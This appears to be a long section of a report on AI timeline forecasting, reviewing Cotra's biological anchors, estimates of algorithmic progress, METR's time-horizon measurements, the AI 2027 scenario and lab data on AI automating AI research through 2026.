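The first row of the table gives 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's median, because it assumes constant growth and she expected growth to slow. In a rough reconstruction of her forecast, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.5-fold a year after that, and the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s, growth then falls to about 1.8-fold a year, and effective compute has grown by a factor of 10^12 by about 2052. Her late date therefore came from expecting growth to slow as well as from underestimating algorithmic progress. The record up to 2025 provides little evidence about the slowdown, because she expected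 most of it later.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's calculation included a second, more debatable change. The new growth rates alone moved the date of full automation from 2040, in the online version of the model, to late 2034, about four years after the date Alexander reports. Crox then guessed that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average over several scenarios was 2030. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% guess could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

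### How much credit the model deserves

Alexander thought the structure of the model had held up, and that progress since 2020 had come from more compute and from algorithms that had the same effect as more compute. In his view, the date was wrong because of one badly estimated input. He also thought the dispute over horizon lengths hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the gap is so large.

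That last point is too strong. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, which takes nine years to cover at the growth rate Cotra expected and almost five at Epoch AI's. Alexander also ruled out the short-horizon anchor because METR's measurements show AI completing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long a task takes people, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before it can learn from the result. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and then completed hours of work would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

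Some readers replied that Alexander had been too generous to the model by blaming its failure on one bad number. They argued that a forecaster who does not understand how intelligence works cannot get a reliable estimate by averaging guesses, even if two absurd guesses happen to cancel out, and that an anchor dominated by nematodes should have raised doubts about the others. They also judged the forecasts by their results. Cotra's median looked about twenty years too late, and Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner.

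Yudkowsky's forecasts are hard to score, however. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he offered few numbers apart from a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, on 2030. Alexander credits him with a sound argument that either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or someone would find a new one. So far most progress has come from existing methods, while Yudkowsky had put more emphasis on new ones.

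The two sides also disagree about whether a new method has appeared. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computing each time the model runs. Alexander called this a kink in the trend and thought it too small to overturn the framework. His critics considered it the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and pointed out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reply was that long reasoning soon takes a lot of computing, so it gives a large one-time gain without changing how performance grows with training. Either way, training compute alone is a worse guide to AI capability than it was in 2020, because part of the improvement now depends on computing that the forecasts didn't count.

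### How fast algorithms improve

The retrospectives rely on a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and estimates of that gain now differ even more than they did when Cotra wrote. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeats the figure of three and attributes the gain to new training techniques and better data. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose new ways of arranging a model's parts and predicting several tokens at once helped it match OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost.

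*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, posted in February 2026, cites three similar estimates of the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, Amodei guessed a fourfold gain a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated a threefold yearly gain from the falling price of using open models. The post disputes what these estimates mean, and puts the improvement in core learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year at most.

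That is almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed. If the post is right, she was right about learning algorithms, and the rest of the gain came from other sources, such as better training data. Her forecast would still have been too slow, since effective compute is meant to include every way of getting more from a training run. But the source of the gains matters for the future, because the supply of better data could run out while researchers keep improving algorithms.

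A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took the models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability score with less training compute than any earlier model, fitted a line through them, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The widely used estimate of a threefold fall each year, by Ho and colleagues (2024), covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. MIRI's estimate includes the later stages, where much of the recent improvement has happened.

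| Source of the estimate | What improves | Yearly gain | Wait for twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms | up to 1.3-fold | 17.9 years or more |
| Epoch AI | Compute needed for fixed performance | about 3-fold | 11.7 years |
| Amodei | All algorithmic progress, by his guess | about 4-fold | 10.4 years |
| MIRI | Compute needed to catch up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 6.8 to 5.1 years |

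The last column assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The shortest waits there are probably misleading. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer who is behind can copy methods known to work and train on text written by stronger models. So a rate measured among developers who are catching up doesn't show how quickly the best models approach a level that nobody has reached.

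Part of the disagreement comes from the problem Christiano found in chess. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought points out that many past improvements to language models reduced loss by more at larger amounts of compute. One such improvement might be worth a factor of two in a small model and a factor of ten in a large one. The forecasts multiply algorithmic progress by compute as if each would have grown without the other. If much of the algorithmic gain appeared only because models were getting bigger, algorithmic progress will slow when spending does, and the corrected forecasts will give dates that are too early.

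Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes supporting evidence from a group at the University of Chicago, which reviewed past advances and ran some small tests of its own. The group found that researchers could not have discovered the largest advances on small models and then scaled them up, because those advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that only a handful of people understand how much software progress matters. Software progress, which did the most to make Cotra's date wrong, is therefore still the quantity that forecasters measure worst.

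### A corrected forecast is still a forecast

A date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, and Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute generally centre on the 2030s. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Crox and Alexander chose which inputs to correct after seeing how 2020 to 2025 had gone. Some current forecasts are also based on Cotra's and Davidson's models, so they share assumptions about how compute turns into capability, and an error in those assumptions would affect them all. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its calibration against, and that its most influential models have had little independent testing.

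Evidence since 2020 has tested the projected growth of the inputs but has hardly tested the thresholds, which Cotra could not measure and nobody has measured since. The anchors do give dates that people can check, if effective compute starts at 10²³ operations in 2020 and grows at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Reached with 3.6-fold growth | Reached with 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
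| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At Epoch AI's rate of growth, effective compute has already passed the median of the lifetime anchor without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That counts against the anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight. Effective compute would pass the medians of the next three anchors between 2029 and 2031, and those anchors together carry more than half the weight. If growth continues at that rate through 2031 and AI still cannot do most of what people do, either the thresholds were wrong or compute was not what AI lacked. The dates in the last two rows are less useful as tests, because reaching those thresholds at this pace would require physical compute to grow more than 50 million-fold between 2020 and 2034, which developers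 may be unable to afford.

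## Extrapolating what AI systems can do, 2025 and 2026

Russell and Norvig could extrapolate chess ratings directly, but general AI had no comparable measure until recently. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) cover a narrow range of difficulty, so early models score close to zero and a few years later every leading model scores close to 100%. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast scores for the AI systems of 2035, because no existing test is hard enough to challenge them.

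METR avoided this problem by grading each task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts one-second and one-month tasks on the same scale, which has no upper limit. METR had also noticed that AI agents seemed to fail more from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for any single step, so length was a sensible guess at what makes a task hard for them.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

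Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks. METR later enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

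Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for a chance of 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had released the model in August 2025. These figures put β at about 0.8, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 about a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

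The 50% success rate is partly an average over different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. It does not show how long the machine takes. A system with a 12-hour horizon might need ten minutes or two days to do work that takes a person 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, but METR does not publish their times, which vary with the company running the model and how METR sets up the agent.

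A doubling of the time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the machine thinks twice as fast. Yudkowsky's 36-month series depends on how fast the researchers think, which can't be worked out from a time horizon. A system also can't reach a long horizon just by working for a long time, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How long a doubling takes

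METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the nearly straight line it gets when plotting horizons against release dates on a logarithmic chart is a real finding. The line's slope depends on which models and tasks are included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the original suite of 170 tasks with the enlarged one.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
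|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In the first row, METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes. This made the recent trend steeper, although none of these systems had changed.

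In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow, so the curves for the strongest systems crossed the 50% line at too long a task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

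That figure was still sensitive to details that should not matter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without them. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because they included a few optimisation problems that Opus 4.6 does very well.

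Estimates are less reliable for systems that can complete the suite's longest tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, and only five take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. When a system passes almost every task, there is little evidence about the task length at which its chance of success falls to one half. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that this length was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

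In November 2026, METR published results from a harder suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

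The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. An error that grew with task length would matter more. If METR's best people attempted the hardest tasks, for example, the longest human times would be too short and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

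### From a horizon to a date

To turn the trend into dates, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses a working day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, METR's fastest and slowest doubling times give very different dates for the three longer milestones:

| Task a system completes half the time | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
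|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 1.7 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| One working month | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours when it came out in September 2026, the horizon had doubled about every 120 days since Opus 4.6, a pace between those in the two columns. The comparison is loose because the two models' figures come from different suites. Still, the slower trend now looks too slow, because it implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, as a METR staff member calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

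Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast by a fixed number of doublings. On GPT-5's curve, the delay is about 2.5 doublings, or seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks instead of one suite of tasks. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each system's ability and each test's difficulty together. A system's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Epoch AI can therefore compare systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' results link the tests.

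Nguyen and Fithian note that the index has no natural unit. Most people have some idea what 12 hours of skilled work involves, but a score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. As with the loss in scaling laws, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend but has no threshold to compare it with.

The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Developers began training models to reason at length at about that time, which could have caused a single jump, but by September 2026 the faster rate had lasted more than two years.

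The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that among the systems METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that conversion, fifteen points a year means a doubling every four months and eight points a year means one every seven and a half months, close to METR's recent and long-run rates respectively. The agreement suggests that both series sped up at about the same time, but it is not independent confirmation, because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements.

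The two measures may be more similar than they look, with METR's chart tracking general ability at software tasks more than task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they rescaled a plain ability score into minutes, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did.

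### *AI 2027* and how it has fared

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project. Its forecast of a superhuman coder in March 2027 relied heavily on METR's trend. In its chart, the first doubling of the 80% horizon takes four months, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. On these assumptions, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 ÷ 0.15 months, or just under 27. Yudkowsky's series is of the same kind, but its doubling times shrink faster.

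The forecasters had a reason for the shrinking doubling time that did not depend on AI doing research. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require several new skills, but going from one-year to two-year projects probably requires few. A system that could match people at tasks of any length would also have an infinite horizon, so if AI ever gets that far, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. That argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when this would happen. METR tried fitting a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date, to data on models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better.

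In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter considered strong evidence against the shrinking doubling time. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months late.

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantitative ones was about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication rather than 23, in early 2028.

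The measured doubling time has not shrunk as the chart assumed. A year into a series like the chart's, the next doubling should take about 2.2 months. The project's quarterly update in April 2026 gave a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and the figure Faisal relays for November is 3.6 months. These fits average over many months, so they could partly hide a recent speed-up, but a halving of the doubling time would probably show.

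Even so, in November 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, an update the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He disagreed with the project, putting the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though, if by the end of 2028 nothing close to it existed and nobody had acted to slow progress. The update followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by that measure, events are several months ahead of the original scenario. Progress can therefore be behind the *AI 2027* scenario on task length while ahead of it on research speed.

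### Panels and forecasting platforms

People who do not extend a single curve mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

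In July 2026, the median predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

These dates are for different events. The institute's panel had to consider AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The stricter Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that automates AI research, which might be possible years before either of the others. Different definitions therefore explain part of the gap of twenty years or more, but probably not most of it, since a forecaster who expected automated research in 2027 would be unlikely to expect the rest to take until 2050.

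Such panels have a poor record of forecasting AI benchmarks, mostly because they underestimate progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

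Metaculus forecasters moved the other way. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded their median date for the first general AI system as 2031 in December 2024. Time horizons then grew faster than the old trend, but by July 2026 the median was one to two years later, still about six years away. Forecasters may have decided that the robot would take longer, or that benchmark results were less related to general ability than they had thought.

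### Clean tasks and real work

Those forecasters would have had good reason to discount benchmarks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as if it showed that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR does not claim this. METR's tasks have clear goals and need no background knowledge of a particular company or code base, so it compares an AI's performance to a new employee's. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

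METR replies that horizons in other fields have followed similar exponential trends, though at different levels. A lower level only delays the date when AI reaches a given horizon. But the method does not work everywhere. METR found that the time a task takes humans hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed at answering questions about video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result from Mertens and colleagues (2026) for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

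Naam makes the objection with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons converted from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long. Forecasters had expected part of this gap, because a specialist can do some of the tasks as much as ten times faster than the people METR timed. Naam also accepts that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. More seriously, he claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

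Whether real work is falling behind depends a great deal on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each band gives rough horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
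|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | a little over 2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | well over a year |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the bands that OpenAI measured. But the result for October agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes. In this fit, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, which would explain why Naam and OpenAI describe the same months so differently.

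METR expects higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, since its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. In these figures they were not. (Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make the progress look smaller than it was.)

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains such gaps by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth, and in the October figures from OpenAI it is about an eighth, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant chance of failure would imply. A 50% success rate is enough when a researcher can easily check the result and try again, but not when a mistake can carry over unnoticed into the next step.

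Tasks that a program cannot score are even harder to place on the curve. In its November suite, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers have made most of their recent gains by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. METR's original tasks were of that kind, so the trend may overstate progress at work such as choosing a research direction.

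### How far a short record reaches

In 2025 the leading systems had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says the trend is visible over several years but not over months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly better, yet the intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

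This kind of noise has little effect on the slope since 2019, because the horizon has grown so much since then, but it has more effect on the faster rates. METR's 89-day doubling time came from about two years of models, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula it is a poor basis for forecasting dates after 2027.

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts year-long tasks anywhere from April 2028 to May 2029. The interval allows for a different selection of tasks but not for a change in the rate itself, which already happened once, in 2024.

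The trend could also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why, beyond the present limit of about 30 hours, a task's difficulty should keep rising steadily with the time it takes a human. If month-long tasks turn out to be little harder for an AI than week-long ones, a small gain in ability will lengthen horizons sharply. If they are much harder, horizons could stop growing while the systems keep improving.

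## Whether AI researchers are changing the pace, 2025 and 2026

The time-scale objection was hypothetical while people did all the research. By 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at one leading laboratory and helped to run its experiments, so forecasters could start looking for an effect on the pace of progress. AI had made small contributions to its own development before. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a 2016 system that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. From 2025 AI agents also took over much of researchers' routine daily work.

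### Forethought's model

In March 2025, Forethought asked what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. Any further progress would have to come from software, which here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that developers build around a model. Better software needs no new factories, so the fabrication delays that limit chip design would not apply. Forethought called runaway progress from software alone a software intelligence explosion.

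In its toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the two researchers finish the next three in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

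Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. Forethought expresses this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Since r is 1 divided by a, the measure of rising difficulty used for chips, by the earlier rule each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up when r is above 1. Like Solomonoff's equations, the model requires more researchers rather than faster ones.

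Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation might take a month. What happens next depends enormously on r:

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

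To estimate r, Forethought compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning to play games from less data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because these gains came while researchers' computing power was also growing.

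Across that range, the time needed for a thousandfold improvement varies from 85 years to about three months, and the tipping point lies in the middle. Forethought concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed, and an estimate with so wide a range can't support a much stronger claim. It also noted that progress could be fast at first even if it was slowing down. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025 with the help of more and better chips.

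### Experiments and training runs

The cut in r reflects how much AI research depends on experiments. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many tests, however many researchers there are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and nearly all the rest for experiments.

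Forethought replied that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. It added that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. It also argued that with abundant AI labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for mistakes before starting it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

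Forethought conceded that growing computing power may have kept making easy discoveries possible, because each increase let researchers try algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before. If hardware were fixed, researchers would lose this source of easy discoveries. The University of Chicago group found that researchers could not have discovered the largest advances on small models, which makes this a serious problem for Forethought's model and suggests that r under fixed hardware belongs in the lower part of Forethought's range.

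Training time is the other obstacle. The largest models train for months, and if that never changed, it would set a minimum time for each generation, as fabrication does for chips. Forethought answered that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. If each generation's run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs would take only three months in total.

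In this example, however, about a third of each gain, counted in doublings, goes toward shortening training runs instead of improving the model. If only training efficiency mattered, an r of 1.4 would in effect fall to about 0.95, and progress would slow down. Forethought judged that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right if r is 2, but less so if r is only a little above 1.

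### What the laboratories report

No laboratory claims to have automated all of its research, so nobody can test Forethought's model directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own measurements of partial automation. Several come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index of research automation that Anthropic added in September. The figures for OpenAI's spending come from a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

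| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a set piece of training code | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
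| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI | near zero, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |

The first row covers lines of code that Anthropic merged into its main code base and could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

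Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not advance its research by four years.

For the speed-up test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic considers the test a fair comparison between models, but warns against treating 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code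 that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which can be made at most twice as fast.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but it can't yet replace a researcher who is choosing well.

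The automation index rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company plans to keep publishing the figures and to bring in outside evaluators.

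In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If the work that Claude leads used to fill 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

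In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Such a system can still save a researcher time, but less than the length of the task suggests.

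OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher stayed at around $150 a day from June into July, then quadrupled by the end of August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The increase shows that researchers found the agents worth using, or at least that OpenAI was willing to pay for them. But spending is an input to research, and it can rise without research going any faster.

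### From more code to more progress

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence for this is an experiment at METR by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), who randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the misjudgement is a reason to doubt surveys. METR made the same criticism of Anthropic's surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated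 R&D" section*, an outside review of a company risk report. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

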